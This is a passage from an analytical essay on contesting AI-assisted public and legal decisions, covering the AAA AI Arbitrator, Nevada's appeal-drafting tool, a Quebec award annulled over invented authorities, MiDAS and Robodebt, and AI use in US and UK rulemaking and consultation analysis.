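In research at Delft, Yurrita Semperena interviewed people about a system for detecting illegal holiday rentals and found that they depended on others, such as frontline officials and third parties, to help them understand and challenge its decisions. Her experiment on the right to contest also suggested that traditional appeals need rethinking for AI. An agency that gives a claimant an explanation and an appeal form has followed the Australian model, but a claimant who does not understand the explanation may also need someone to talk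 to about it.

Even lawyers struggle to contest the results of forensic software. For *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt*, Jin and Salehi interviewed 17 people in the US public defence community about software that the government uses to identify and convict suspects. Some of this software analyses DNA from several people mixed in a single sample. A laboratory analyst enters an estimate of how many people contributed to the sample, and the program calculates how much more likely the DNA evidence would be if the defendant had contributed than if an unknown person had contributed instead. To challenge the result, a defence lawyer would need to know what the analyst assumed and how well the program performs on similar samples.

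Participants said that the practices and policies of software developers and users severely limited what they could find out. When judges allowed rigorous scrutiny, prosecutors and companies sometimes withdrew the evidence. That may help the current defendant, but nobody examines the software, and the next defendant has to start again. With ArgEval, by contrast, correcting one patient's advice improved the advice for others.

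Access to the software is of little use without expertise. The defenders relied on colleagues and expert witnesses to decide what information to request, find possible flaws and explain them in court. Suitable experts were hard to find, and many offices could not afford to employ their own. The defenders also had to persuade judges and jurors who tended not to question the software.

Public defenders also have little time. *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt* cites a national survey in which almost three-quarters of county public defender offices exceeded the recommended maximum of 400 minor or 150 serious cases per lawyer a year. Some defenders in New Orleans had so many minor cases that they could spend only seven minutes on each client. A lawyer cannot investigate how a program works in seven minutes, even if its developer discloses everything.

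People may not know there is anything to contest. Many US police departments treat a facial recognition match as a lead rather than grounds for arrest. The prosecution may then rely on evidence that police found later, and the defence may never learn that the investigation began with a match. Lyons and colleagues cite reports by the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, that some US states failed to notify people of algorithmic decisions, explain them adequately or say how to appeal.

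They also describe a survey by Myers West of 519 social media users whose platforms moderated content. Of these, 230 had appealed, and many had trouble doing so, for instance because they received no instructions or no reply. Losing a post matters less than losing a benefit, but the users who appealed had tried to contest a real decision, unlike the participants in vignette experiments.

The right remedy depends on what prevents a person from contesting a decision. Telling the claimant with the repaid loan which deposit is in question would solve much of the problem. A defendant facing DNA evidence may receive full notice and still need an expert to contest it. Public defenders at least have legal training and colleagues to ask, while most people disputing a benefits decision have neither.

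### When a hearing makes a poor process look fair

These findings support a serious objection to judging a hearing by how satisfied people are with it. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, a hearing raised the ratings even though John always lost. Participants could not tell whether the decision was right or whether anything John said could have changed it. An agency could likewise give every claimant a polite interview, ignore the answers and report that satisfaction had risen. The interview might do harm if claimants who feel heard are less likely to appeal against a wrong demand.

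Defenders of hearings can argue that people have good reasons to value being heard even when they lose. Research on procedural justice suggests that people are more willing to obey the law when they think legal procedures are fair. But obedience is a benefit only when the decision is right. A claimant who feels respected and repays money she never owed is worse off than one who gets angry and appeals. The relational theory of justice doesn't justify a sham interview either, because its defenders require officials to listen attentively.

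An agency could test the objection by randomly offering some claimants a conversation with an official before it decides. It would record how satisfied claimants in both groups were, whether the decision changed and whether they appealed. Independent reviewers would then investigate a random sample of cases from each group, including those of people who never appealed.

Suppose the software proposes 100 wrong demands in each group. Without the conversation, 40 people appeal successfully, so 60 wrong debts remain. If the conversation leads officials to withdraw 50 demands and 20 of the other 50 people appeal successfully, only 30 remain. But if the conversation changes no decisions and reassures people so much that only 25 appeal, 75 wrong debts remain even if every appeal succeeds. A satisfaction survey might show the same improvement in both cases.

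A vignette experiment could test another part of the objection without putting real claimants at risk. All participants would read about and rate the same hearing, but half would also be told that the decision-maker had settled the result beforehand. If that half gave much lower ratings, it would suggest that people value the hearing largely because they believe it can affect the result. If both halves gave about the same ratings, it would suggest that people value the courtesy itself, and high ratings would not be evidence that an agency's hearings can change its decisions.

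## Hybrid decisions in arbitration, benefits appeals and courts

The timing of a hearing partly determines whether it can change the result. The parties can shape the decision-maker's view of the case if they speak before that view has formed, but they have much less influence if software has already drafted the decision and they never see the draft. Following a case through a working system shows at which steps the parties can still affect the result. When errors got through, court files and public inquiries sometimes show why.

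### The AI Arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association, a non-profit that administers private dispute resolution, launched its AI Arbitrator in November 2025. It was initially open only to two-party construction disputes decided on documents alone (American Arbitration Association, *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025). For example, a subcontractor might claim 60,000 dollars for extra work that the main contractor says it never approved. The system was trained on more than 1,500 earlier construction awards (National Law Review, *The AI Arbitrator Is Here*, 2026).

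Both parties must opt in to arbitration under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2025). They consent to the AI Arbitrator making "a preliminary decision", which a human arbitrator reviews, validates and finalises. On its web page *AI Arbitrator*, the Association tells potential users that the tool "does not make case decisions on its own". Both statements can be true if only a binding decision counts as a decision. The rules are more informative because they make clear that the software will propose a winner before the arbitrator has settled on one.

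The claimant pays $2,500, which covers the Association's fee and the human arbitrator's pay. The AI Arbitrator selects the human arbitrator from the Association's roster, and either party can object, for example because of bias. The case then goes through these stages, though the human arbitrator's appointment can come earlier or later.

| Stage | What the software does | What people can do |
|---|---|---|
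| Submissions | Summarises each party's claims, exhibits and legal authorities | Each party corrects the summary of its own material |
| Case summary | Describes the dispute, with a timeline and the key issues | Both parties comment, and the arbitrator reads their comments |
| Issue analysis | Summarises and analyses each key issue | The arbitrator edits the issues and comments on the analysis |
| Draft award | Proposes an outcome with brief reasons | The arbitrator approves, edits or rewrites it |
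| Final award | Notifies the parties | The arbitrator signs, and the parties can ask for corrections of clerical, typographical or calculation errors |

The parties can correct the software's summary of their arguments, but they never see the issue analysis or the draft award, so they cannot correct its conclusions. Suppose the construction contract requires written approval for extra work, and the subcontractor relies on a text message from the site manager. The case summary describes both accurately, so the parties accept it. The issue analysis then treats the text message as falling short of written approval, overlooking a clause that defines "written" to include electronic messages. The subcontractor could easily point out the clause, but by this stage only the arbitrator can notice the mistake.

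In an ordinary arbitration, the parties don't normally see a draft award either, and showing them one would invite the loser to argue the case again. But the arbitrator there usually forms a first view by reading what the parties wrote. Omer Er, a lawyer quoted in Mealey's International Arbitration Report's *International Arbitration Experts Discuss The Use Of An AI Arbitrator*, thinks the arbitrator's task changes from deciding afresh to assessing a machine's reasoning, and that this requires an active editor. The Association could keep the draft award private and still show the parties the issue analysis, with a few days to comment. That would let them respond to the reasoning, but it would use up some of the time saved.

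The design does improve on a single signature at the end, because the arbitrator can redirect the software before it proposes an outcome, for instance by adding the meaning of "written" to the list of issues. It is unclear how much arbitrators use this opportunity. Mondaq's *Would You Let AI Arbitrate Your Dispute?* criticises the Association for not publishing firm guidance on how deeply the arbitrator must review the submissions and the award. The award is normally due within five business days of the end of the parties' feedback. At a hypothetical 400 dollars an hour, the claimant's whole fee would pay for little more than six hours of an arbitrator's time, even if the Association kept none of it.

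### Savings without case numbers

The Association reports that early cases finished 20 to 25 per cent faster and cost at least 35 per cent less. Before the launch, its president, Bridget McCormack, had estimated savings of 25 to 30 per cent in time and 30 to 50 per cent in cost, according to LawNext's *AAA Readies November Launch of AI-Powered Arbitrator for Construction Disputes* (2025).

The Association reports these figures without an outside audit or the number of cases behind them. It sensibly compares them with figures for traditional documents-only construction arbitrations, but parties who opt in may have simpler disputes or get on better than those who do not. Much of the timetable is also outside the software's control. The respondent has ten business days to answer the claim, and three rounds of submissions can each take another ten. If everyone uses all of this time, eight weeks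 pass before the award stage.

The Association also doesn't publish how often arbitrators change the drafts, although it probably has the data, since LawNext reports that their edits are used to improve the system. An overall revision rate would mean little, as with the edited questionnaires in Colorado, but a count of how often arbitrators changed the winner or the sum awarded would be useful. Arbitrators who tested the system reviewed case materials 30 to 50 per cent faster and remained confident in the outcomes. Their confidence is weak evidence of accuracy, since an arbitrator who missed the clause about electronic messages would also have been confident.

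Parties may also learn to write for the software. The Association has announced a Resolution Simulator that uses the same AI reasoning to predict how an arbitrator might decide. Dechert's *Arbitration* (2026) suggests that parties use it for a trial run and write their submissions with "AI readability" in mind. A company could go further by testing five versions of its argument and filing the one that did best. The other side would then face an argument chosen for its effect on the system that drafts the award. Dechert reports plans to extend the AI Arbitrator to other types of dispute later in 2026, although the Association considers it unsuitable for cases with live witnesses or complex facts, at least for now.

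A party that suspects the arbitrator of rubber-stamping will find it hard to prove. Under the rules, the parties agree not to call the arbitrator or the Association's staff to testify. They can request documents stored on the platform, but the Association determines which are privileged or confidential. The arbitrator cannot revisit the decision on the claims after signing. Two companies with lawyers may reasonably accept these terms in exchange for a cheaper award, particularly since they can choose a non-binding one, but people who depend on a public benefit are in a different position.

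### Nevada's unemployment appeals

In Nevada, a person who loses unemployment benefits can appeal to a referee, a state employee who hears the evidence and issues a written decision. The state's employment department has bought a Google tool to draft these decisions. According to Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025), the referee holds the hearing by video. The tool then compares the transcript with relevant cases and state and federal law, and recommends a decision, which the referee verifies.

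The department hoped to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes, according to *Speed, Accuracy, and Risk* (2024). The referee's review would add another 10 to 30 minutes, for a total of 15 to 35, according to an agency spokesperson in The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*. The same article reports that the process takes from ten minutes to several hours without AI. The tool could therefore save more than two hours on a difficult case but add time to the easiest ones. The backlog that led the state to look for a tool has also subsided.

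The state approved the contract in August 2024, but the tool was not accurate enough at first. AP (2026) reported on 10 March 2026 that the department was about to introduce it, at a total cost of $2.6 million. The department had introduced it by the time The Nevada Independent published a later opinion piece, *Wrong answers, faster*, which objects that claimants cannot opt out and might not know that software is writing the ruling. None of these accounts includes error rates, reversals or measured time savings from live appeals, so the reduction from three hours to five minutes remains a target.

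The contract requires the tool to be right 90 per cent of the time in the judgment of state workers. At exactly that rate, referees would have to catch 100 wrong drafts in every 1,000 appeals. Because state workers decide what counts as correct, the requirement also cannot detect errors that they share with the tool.

In tests on old appeals, the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and did not gather information from all the documents. The department's director, Christopher Sewell, said it had fixed both problems. A referee could have caught a wrong citation by looking up the law, but could have noticed missing information only by knowing what was in the file.

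Nevada's referees have an advantage here over the human arbitrators who work with the AI Arbitrator, because the referees hold the hearing. A referee who remembers a witness describing a broken forklift may notice that the draft does not mention it. This advantage depends on the same referee reviewing the draft soon after the hearing. In 2024, The Nevada Independent described the original plan as sending the AI's ruling to "a state employee" to check. Someone who had not been at the hearing would have only the transcript and the documents.

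A factual error is especially serious because a court may be unable to correct it. In Nevada, a claimant who loses an unemployment case before the referee can appeal to the Board of Review and then to court. But under the state's unemployment statute, the court decides only questions of law and must accept the Board's findings of fact if evidence supports them and there was no fraud.

Suppose a warehouse worker resigned because her supervisor ignored her complaints about the forklift. She testifies that she complained twice and submits a text message to prove it, while the supervisor testifies that she never complained. The tool overlooks the message and drafts a finding that she did not complain. The referee signs it and the Board leaves it in place. A judge might well have believed the worker, but the finding stands because the supervisor's testimony supports it. If the draft had instead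 applied the wrong section of the statute, the judge could have corrected the error. A referee with only ten minutes for review should therefore probably spend most of them on the evidence, even though legal citations are quicker to check.

### An award built on invented authorities

Arbitration awards get even less scrutiny from courts than agency decisions do. In Quebec, a court cannot set an award aside because the arbitrator got the law wrong. It can do so only on a few grounds, including that the arbitrator did not follow the applicable procedure. In April 2026, a court rejected an award on that ground after the arbitrator had relied on invented legal authorities.

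The Quebec Superior Court case *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026) began with a care provider's claim for about 1.2 million dollars for a period when it had beds available but received no payment. The health authority gave its final refusal in November 2021. The parties' agreement allowed 90 days to send a formal notice of disagreement, but the provider's association did not send one until August 2024. The arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, dismissed the claim in August 2025 because the notice was late.

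In his award, the arbitrator supported this conclusion with a scholarly article, three court judgments and an earlier arbitration award. The article could not be found, the judgments did not exist, and their reference numbers led to unrelated cases. A Quebec legal publisher confirmed that the earlier award did not exist either. A real decision with a similar number concerned a 30-day limit set by statute, while the arbitrator had cited the nonexistent one for a limit set by contract. He used no other authorities to support his own reasoning.

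The claimants, who had lost the arbitration, exposed the problem by looking up the references and filing the results as evidence. The health authority argued that the court should not conclude the arbitrator had used AI without hearing from an expert. Justice Sheehan answered that the claimants had to prove AI use only on the balance of probabilities, and that anyone could check what the reference numbers referred to.

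The judge gave three reasons for treating this as a breach of procedure and not just bad legal research. Parties who choose an arbitrator, in this case from a list of ten, are entitled to that person's decision. Writing reasons also tests a first impression, because a judge who tries to justify a conclusion sometimes discovers that it is wrong. Finally, arbitrators must not discuss a case with outsiders while deciding it. An arbitrator may use clerks and research assistants but must remain responsible for the reasons. Since every legal source behind the award was fictitious, the judge inferred that Jeanniot had delegated his authority and failed to review the result.

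Jeanniot disputes this. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) reports that he told a trade publication he had drafted the award himself and then asked a legal AI tool to add authorities, which he did not validate. A comment posted under his name below Droit-inc's *Hallucinations juridiques* (2026) gives much the same account and adds that his duty of reserve had kept him from correcting the court's incomplete picture.

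If Jeanniot's account is right, the judge's inference went too far, because false references prove that nobody checked them, not that software did the reasoning. The award would still have a serious fault, because Jeanniot gave the parties authorities that had played no part in his decision, the kind of after-the-fact justification Cobbe warns about. He also lost the chance to test his view against real cases. Quebec's Court of Appeal had upheld a contractual deadline for giving notice of a claim, which supported the health authority's position. An arbitrator who had read that judgment might have reached the same result for good reasons.

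The court rejected the claimants' other argument, that the 90-day deadline was contrary to public policy. The award therefore failed because of how the arbitrator had produced it, even though the outcome may have been lawful. The ruling resembles *Tickner* in this respect, where the minister's failure to consider the representations was enough to invalidate the decision. But it is narrower, because the judge asked how much the breach affected the award. He accepted that an award might survive if the arbitrator had used AI very little or only on a minor issue, and that a court hearing an ordinary appeal might uphold a decision despite such a breach if the result was sound.

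The parties lost the benefit of a quick and final decision because the references went unchecked. More than eight months after the award, the court gave them 60 days to choose a new arbitrator, who may dismiss the claim again.

Mayer Brown thinks the principles in the ruling apply beyond Quebec. Those principles would not automatically invalidate an award from the AI Arbitrator, whose users have agreed to let software make a preliminary decision. On the Quebec court's reasoning, the human arbitrator would depart from the agreed procedure by not really reviewing that decision, though a party could rarely prove it.

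### Two American court orders

In July 2025 two federal judges in the United States withdrew decisions containing errors that came from AI. Judge Julien Neals in New Jersey had refused to dismiss a shareholder lawsuit against a pharmaceutical company. The company's lawyers wrote to him that his opinion contained invented quotations and misstated the outcomes of earlier cases. In Mississippi, Judge Henry Wingate had temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public education. The state's lawyers noticed that his order named parties who were not in the case and quoted words that were not in the law.

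Both judges explained what had happened in letters to Senator Charles Grassley, who published them that October. An intern in Judge Neals's office had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission. A law clerk in Judge Wingate's office had used Perplexity, another AI tool, to help draft the order. Both judges wrote that their offices had released the drafts before the usual checks. Judge Wingate has since required a second clerk to review each draft and staff to attach printed copies of all cited cases.

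According to the judges, nobody had carried out the review that should have caught these errors, so the failures were not automation bias. Attaching the cited cases is a good remedy for invented quotations, but it would not reveal an argument that a draft leaves out. The Default Assistant's links to the original pages have the same limitation.

In Quebec, New Jersey and Mississippi, lawyers for the losing side caught the errors. They had a reason to read the decision closely, the training to recognise something odd and access to the sources. A benefits claimant without a lawyer may have the same reason to read closely but lack the training and access. In a debt case that ends in default judgment, the losing side might not read the decision before the plaintiff tries to collect.

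The errors were also easy to demonstrate once someone looked for them. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* raises the question of how anyone would detect excessive reliance on AI when there are no such glaring mistakes. The three cases prove that invented authorities can pass from a drafting tool into a signed decision, and show how they did so. Nobody knows how often this happens, because nobody knows how many decisions judges and arbitrators draft with AI, or how many errors the losing side overlooks. Even a complete list of invented citations would leave out the more common kind of mistake, in which the law is right but a document is missing.

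Courts have responded mainly by restricting the use of AI. The Canadian Press' *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Quebec's courts, from the municipal courts to the Court of Appeal, issued joint guidelines that limit judges' use of generative AI and require that judging remain a human responsibility. Such rules make it clear who is to blame for errors, but they will prevent errors only if judges and their staff follow them when nobody is checking. The New Jersey intern used AI despite a rule against it.

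### Michigan's fraud determinations

Finding out how often a system goes wrong requires reopening the cases that nobody contested. Michigan did this after its unemployment agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to accuse people of fraud. MiDAS used fixed rules, not a language model, and the agency let it decide fraud cases automatically from October 2013 until August 2015.

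The system compared claimants' reports with employers' reports. One way it could produce false matches was by spreading a person's earnings evenly over a three-month period. Suppose a woman earned 6,000 dollars in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, lost her job and correctly reported no income for the last seven. If her earnings were spread evenly, she would appear to have earned about 460 dollars every week and to have concealed income in the seven weeks when she claimed benefit.

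When MiDAS found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a short questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer used. If no reply came within about ten days, MiDAS could treat the silence as an admission and record fraud without anyone examining the case. The claimant could then have to repay the benefit plus a penalty of up to four times that amount. The process formally allowed claimants to change the outcome by replying, but many did not know they had been asked anything.

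The state later reviewed the fraud findings from this period. Of 40,195 cases that the computer had decided alone, 85 per cent (roughly 34,000) were wrong. Of another 22,589 cases in which a person had some involvement, 44 per cent (roughly 10,000) were wrong.

If the two groups had contained similar cases, human involvement would have prevented almost half of the errors. But the cases were not assigned at random. Staff may have handled more cases with stronger evidence of fraud, or more in which the claimant had answered the questionnaire, and those answers may have prevented errors as much as the staff did. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that staff improved decisions.

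It is much stronger evidence that their involvement did not make the process safe, because a 44 per cent error rate is indefensible for accusations of fraud, however the agency selected the cases. The figure does not measure careful review, since "some involvement" could mean anything from a full investigation to moving a file to the next stage. It also cannot be applied to Nevada, where a referee hears both sides before the software drafts anything.

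MiDAS also shows why a low number of appeals can be misleading. People who never received the notice could not contest the accusation in time, and some learned of it only when the state took their tax refunds or part of their wages.

### Robodebt and the burden of proof

Australia's Robodebt scheme made a similar mistake about earnings on a larger scale. From 2015 to 2019, the government compared the income that benefit recipients had reported with annual income figures from the tax office. Entitlement depended on income in each fortnight, but the scheme often divided the annual figure equally across 26 fortnights.

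A man might earn 2,000 dollars in each of 13 fortnights and then spend the rest of the year unemployed and on benefits. His annual income would be 26,000 dollars, which averages to 1,000 dollars a fortnight. Under the scheme, he would therefore appear to have earned 13,000 dollars during the period when he reported no income. The averaging would cause this error, even though his reports and the tax office's figure were both correct.

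A Royal Commission found in 2023 that Robodebt had in effect reversed the burden of proof. The law required the department to prove that a person owed a debt, and an average could not show what someone had earned in a particular fortnight. Under the scheme, however, the department asked people to explain the discrepancy and used the average if they did not reply or had no evidence. Some needed payslips that were several years old, from employers that had closed. Officials had previously done more of this work themselves, for example by asking employers for records.

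The department could have described its letters as a chance to be heard, like the letter that would help the claimant with the repaid loan. Such letters can protect people, but they harm those who cannot answer fully if the agency lacks adequate evidence of its own and treats an incomplete answer as proof of the debt.

Some people appealed successfully. From 2017, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that reviewed government decisions, held in several cases that income averaging alone did not prove a debt. The Commission criticised the department's response to these decisions. The department did not challenge them at the tribunal's second level, where a decision would normally have been public, and first-level decisions were not published. This meant the department could comply in each successful case and keep averaging everyone else's income.

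In November 2019, the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt the scheme had based on averaging was invalid. By then the scheme had raised about 1.76 billion Australian dollars in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. The Commission's report shows that successful appeals can fail to correct a system and explains how that happened in this case. It cannot show how often other agencies treat appeals the same way.

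Each average was arithmetically correct, so the software did not cause this part of the failure, and a reviewer who checked every calculation would not have fixed it. The people who understood the error, the claimants who had won and the tribunal members who had agreed with them, could not change the rule for anyone else. If the department had been required either to appeal against such a decision or to apply it to everyone in the same position, the averaging could have stopped more than two years earlier.

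## AI in rulemaking and public consultation

Agencies have begun to use AI both to write rules and to read public comments on them. A benefits agency that wants to treat every undeclared deposit as income can propose a rule and invite comments before applying it. A debt adviser might reply that some deposits are loan repayments. If the agency changes the rule in response, the comment protects thousands of claimants who would otherwise have to appeal individually.

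### From a proposal to a court's review

In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets the usual sequence for making rules. An agency publishes a proposal, anyone may send written comments, and the agency considers them and publishes a final rule with its reasons. People can ask a court to set the rule aside as "arbitrary and capricious". Courts often check closely for errors of fact and logic (Ascher, 2026, *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*). An agency that ignores a significant comment also risks losing in court (Broughel, 2026, *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*). Repealing a rule, as the agency did in *State Farm*, normally takes the same steps.

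The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Administrative Rulemaking, Guidance, and Enforcement Procedures* (2026), which covers how the department makes rules, is a small example of the sequence. The department published the proposal in May 2025, accepted comments for a month and received 18. One commenter asked it to publish the complaints it relies on when it proposes a rule, and to stop relying on complaints it is still investigating. The department agreed to publish the complaints or a summary of them. It refused the other request, reasoning that people could now dispute the complaints in their comments. It published the final rule in April 2026.

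This exchange was dialogic because one commenter's reasons changed the text. The department gave a weaker answer to commenters who feared that the new procedures would delay safety rules. It replied that safety was its "number one priority", though it said elsewhere that past experience suggested any delay would be minimal.

AI can enter at every stage.

| Stage | What the agency does | What AI can do |
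|---|---|---|
| Choosing a subject | Decides which rule to make, change or repeal | Search existing rules for candidates |
| Proposal | Publishes a draft and the reasons for it | Draft the text and the reasons |
| Comments | Collects and reads what people send | Group comments by theme and summarise them |
| Final rule | Answers significant comments and explains its choices | Draft the answers and the explanation |
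| Court review | Defends the rule | Help either side search the documents for errors |

The search for candidates is the hardest of these uses for outsiders to see, because it happens before the agency publishes anything. The Regulatory Review's *Robots Reviewing Agency Rules* (2021) reports law professor Catherine Sharkey's warning that using AI to update rules may reduce transparency and accountability. The National Academy of Public Administration is more hopeful. It expects that software that tags the text of rules by meaning will find duplicates and help people locate the parts of a proposal that affect them.

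### Drafting rules with Gemini

In January 2026, ProPublica reported that the Transportation Department planned to draft rules with a version of Google's Gemini. More than 100 employees had attended a demonstration the month before. One of them recalled the presenter claiming that Gemini could do 80 to 90 per cent of the work of writing regulations. According to notes of a later meeting, the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said that Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes to produce a draft rule. He wanted rules to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days.

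Neither figure was measured. In the demonstration, Gemini produced a document resembling a notice of a proposed rule, but one employee recalled that it seemed to lack the text of the rule itself, which would go into the Code of Federal Regulations.

Even if Gemini could write 80 per cent of a good draft, the department would save less than 80 per cent of its time, because staff would have to check Gemini's work. Suppose a draft takes staff 200 hours to write. Writing their fifth of it would take 40 hours, and checking Gemini's part would take 80 if checking takes half as long as writing, so the department would save 40 per cent. The department also has fewer people to do the checking. Since January 2025 it has had a net loss of nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 lawyers.

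The explanatory text that comes before a rule contains the agency's reasons and its answers to comments, and courts rely on it when they decide whether the rule is lawful. The presenter reportedly called most of this text "word salad". Using an AI tool to produce it quickly and carelessly creates work for the agency's lawyers later. Zerzan seemed untroubled by this. According to the notes, he said "We want good enough" and "We're flooding the zone."

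Ascher writes that language models are "reportedly set to do the deciding" at the department, which goes further than ProPublica's account, in which staff correct the drafts. How much the two accounts differ depends on how staff approach that task. One employee understood the job as proofreading, and a proofreader may correct a wrong citation without ever asking whether the agency should have chosen a different rule.

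The department's own procedures also limit how much time a quick first draft can save. Its rule that drew 18 comments took more than ten months from the end of the comment period to publication. The same rule adds another round of notice for department regulations that cost the economy at least $100 million a year or eliminate a large number of jobs.

### DOGE's plans for repeal

The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting body associated with Elon Musk, proposed using AI to help abolish half of all federal regulations, according to leaked DOGE slides that The Washington Post described in July 2025. In a passage of the slides quoted by ProPublica, DOGE promised that the program "automatically drafts all submission documents for attorneys to edit".

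Skerry, in *Trump's AI-ification of the Rulemaking Process*, describes SweetREX, a tool developed by DOGE associate Christopher Sweet. It could find rules to eliminate, draft the proposals, analyse hundreds of thousands of comments and draft the final rules. Each agency would decide how much human oversight or approval to add. Sweet pitched it to the federal housing department, but it is unclear whether anyone there used it. Skerry writes for Public Citizen, an advocacy group that opposes the unfettered use of AI in rulemaking.

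If one tool did all of this, it would summarise objections to repealing rules that it had selected for repeal. Suppose it marks a rule on the storage of pipeline repair records as outdated, and an engineer comments that inspectors still use the records to find weak welds. A summary based on the assumption that the rule is obsolete could easily present this comment as a preference for existing practice. A separate tool, or an official who had no part in choosing the rule, would be more likely to identify the comment as evidence that the rule is not obsolete.

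Demand for such tools will probably outlast DOGE, because federal agencies have to find rules to repeal and justify repealing them. An executive order requires agencies to identify at least ten existing rules for elimination for each significant new one, and the Transportation Department wrote this policy into its procedures in April 2026.

### What agencies have disclosed

One Transportation Department employee told ProPublica that the department had already used AI to draft a still-unpublished Federal Aviation Administration rule. The department did not respond to ProPublica's questions. The closest thing to an official reply is the department's internal AI policy (U.S. Department of Transportation, 2026), whose header is dated 26 August. It requires a qualified and responsible employee to review and validate the results when staff use AI for a "final DOT action document". This is a human-in-the-loop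 requirement, but "final DOT action document" may not cover proposed rules, and the policy does not specify what validation involves.

The policy also requires the department to keep AI prompts and outputs for seven days and then destroy them. Staff must first move anything that counts as an official record into a records system. If an official does not regard a prompt such as "give me reasons to repeal this" as a record, it will be destroyed long before anyone can challenge the rule.

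Other agencies have disclosed their use of AI in general terms. According to *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026), the Treasury reported a tool that can identify regulations to rescind and draft regulatory documents, and several agencies are developing tools to sort comments. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses generative AI to analyse comments, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*. Such disclosures rarely show whether AI wrote a particular rule. In *Feds' Use Of AI In Permitting, Rulemaking Raises Concerns*, Rodriguez (2025) found that lawyers had trouble learning why, how and when environmental agencies used these tools.

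### What courts have decided

As of early October 2026, no court was known to have ruled on a challenge to a regulation over an agency's use of AI to draft it. This may be partly because agencies disclose little about their use of AI, and people cannot challenge what they do not know about.

In the closest case, two DOGE employees in 2025 gave ChatGPT descriptions of hundreds of grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities and asked whether each related "at all to DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). The government cancelled more than 1,400 grants, including one to a whaling museum that wanted to offer visitors an "inclusive" experience. Ascher (2026), in *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI*, reports that a federal court found the cancellations unconstitutional in May 2026. The government argued that ChatGPT's answers had only provided context. The court replied that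 the classifications were "the Government's own" because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and adopted the answers.

An agency that adopts a model's reasons for a rule would therefore struggle to blame the model for them. The ruling does not settle how carefully an official must check those reasons. Ascher thinks there are reasonable but "untested" arguments that an agency breaks the law if it merely proofreads a model's draft, because the agency itself must consider the relevant factors and the comments. A challenger making this argument would have to overcome the Supreme Court's warning in the *Morgan* dispute against probing officials' minds. The challenger would win more easily by showing that the rule contains a false statement or that the agency left an important comment unanswered.

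### Fifty thousand responses in two hours

In 2025 the British government used Consult, part of a set of AI programs named Humphrey, to analyse evidence for an independent review of the water industry. *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports the government's claim that Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses into themes in about two hours, for £240. Experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. The government estimates that such tools could save 75,000 days of manual analysis a year.

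The sorting cost about half a penny per response. The 22 hours of checks average about 1.6 seconds per response, so the experts cannot have read everything. Reading every response for a minute would have taken 833 hours.

At a minute each, they could still have read 1,320 responses, or 2.6 per cent of the total. If they had chosen these at random and found that Consult had put 90 per cent under the right themes, the rate for all the responses would probably be between 88 and 92 per cent. They could also have read the list of themes and merged those that overlapped. This may well be enough for an official who wants to know which subjects people raised most often. Checking Consult's work this way also compares favourably with having a tired team read 50,000 responses over several months and sort them inconsistently.

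Ruth Fox, director of the Hansard Society, which studies the British parliament, told Stokel-Walker that people still need to check whether the themes and sentiment are accurate. She also wants governments to declare when and how they use such tools. A declaration would be most useful if it included how many responses people had read in full and how officials had chosen those responses.

### Whether a rare objection survives

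Because a consultation is not a vote, a single response may be enough to show an agency that its proposed rule is bad. Several of the changes to the Transportation Department's procedures came from one commenter or a few. Staff could read all 18 comments. In a consultation with 50,000 comments, a point that only one person makes appears in 0.002 per cent of them.

A tool that sorts comments typically uses a language model to suggest themes, merges similar ones and then assigns each response to one or more of them. Merging makes the results easier to read, but it can hide an unusual point. Suppose the benefits agency receives 50,000 responses to its proposal on deposits. Most either call the rule harsh or welcome action against fraud. Five debt advisers explain that repaid loans would count as income, which contradicts another of the agency's rules. The tool correctly places all five under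 "the rule is unfair", alongside 20,000 others. The official then reads that many respondents consider the rule unfair, but does not learn about the contradiction.

A random check would probably not catch this, because a sample of 1,320 has only about a one in eight chance of including any of the five responses. An accuracy figure would not reveal it either. A tool that handled every response correctly except these five would be 99.99 per cent accurate, and in this example the five might not even count as errors, because the tool assigned them to a reasonable theme.

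If 1,000 responses fit no theme, the experts could instead use about 17 of their 22 hours to read all of them, at a minute each. They could also have the software pick out responses that mention a law, a figure or a group of people missing from the summary of their theme. The government's figures for time and cost don't measure how well this works. To test it, the agency could write 20 realistic responses with serious objections, hide them among the real ones and count how many reach the officials who decide.

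Commenters also want to know what happened to their point. American agencies must respond to significant comments, so the debt advisers could check the final rule for a response to their objection and go to court if there was none. But if a model groups the comments and an official or another model answers each group, the agency may reply to "the rule is unfair" with a paragraph about the importance of preventing fraud, which would not answer the advisers' objection. An agency could avoid this by giving each commenter a link from their comment to the reply meant to address it, much as Vasileiou and colleagues recommend linking arguments to their source. If the agency also allowed a short period for corrections, anyone whose point had been missed could say so before the rule took effect.

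The British responses informed an independent water review rather than the text of a binding rule. Losing a point at that stage does less immediate damage because people can raise it again when the government proposes legislation, though they may not realise they need to.

### When the comments are machine-written

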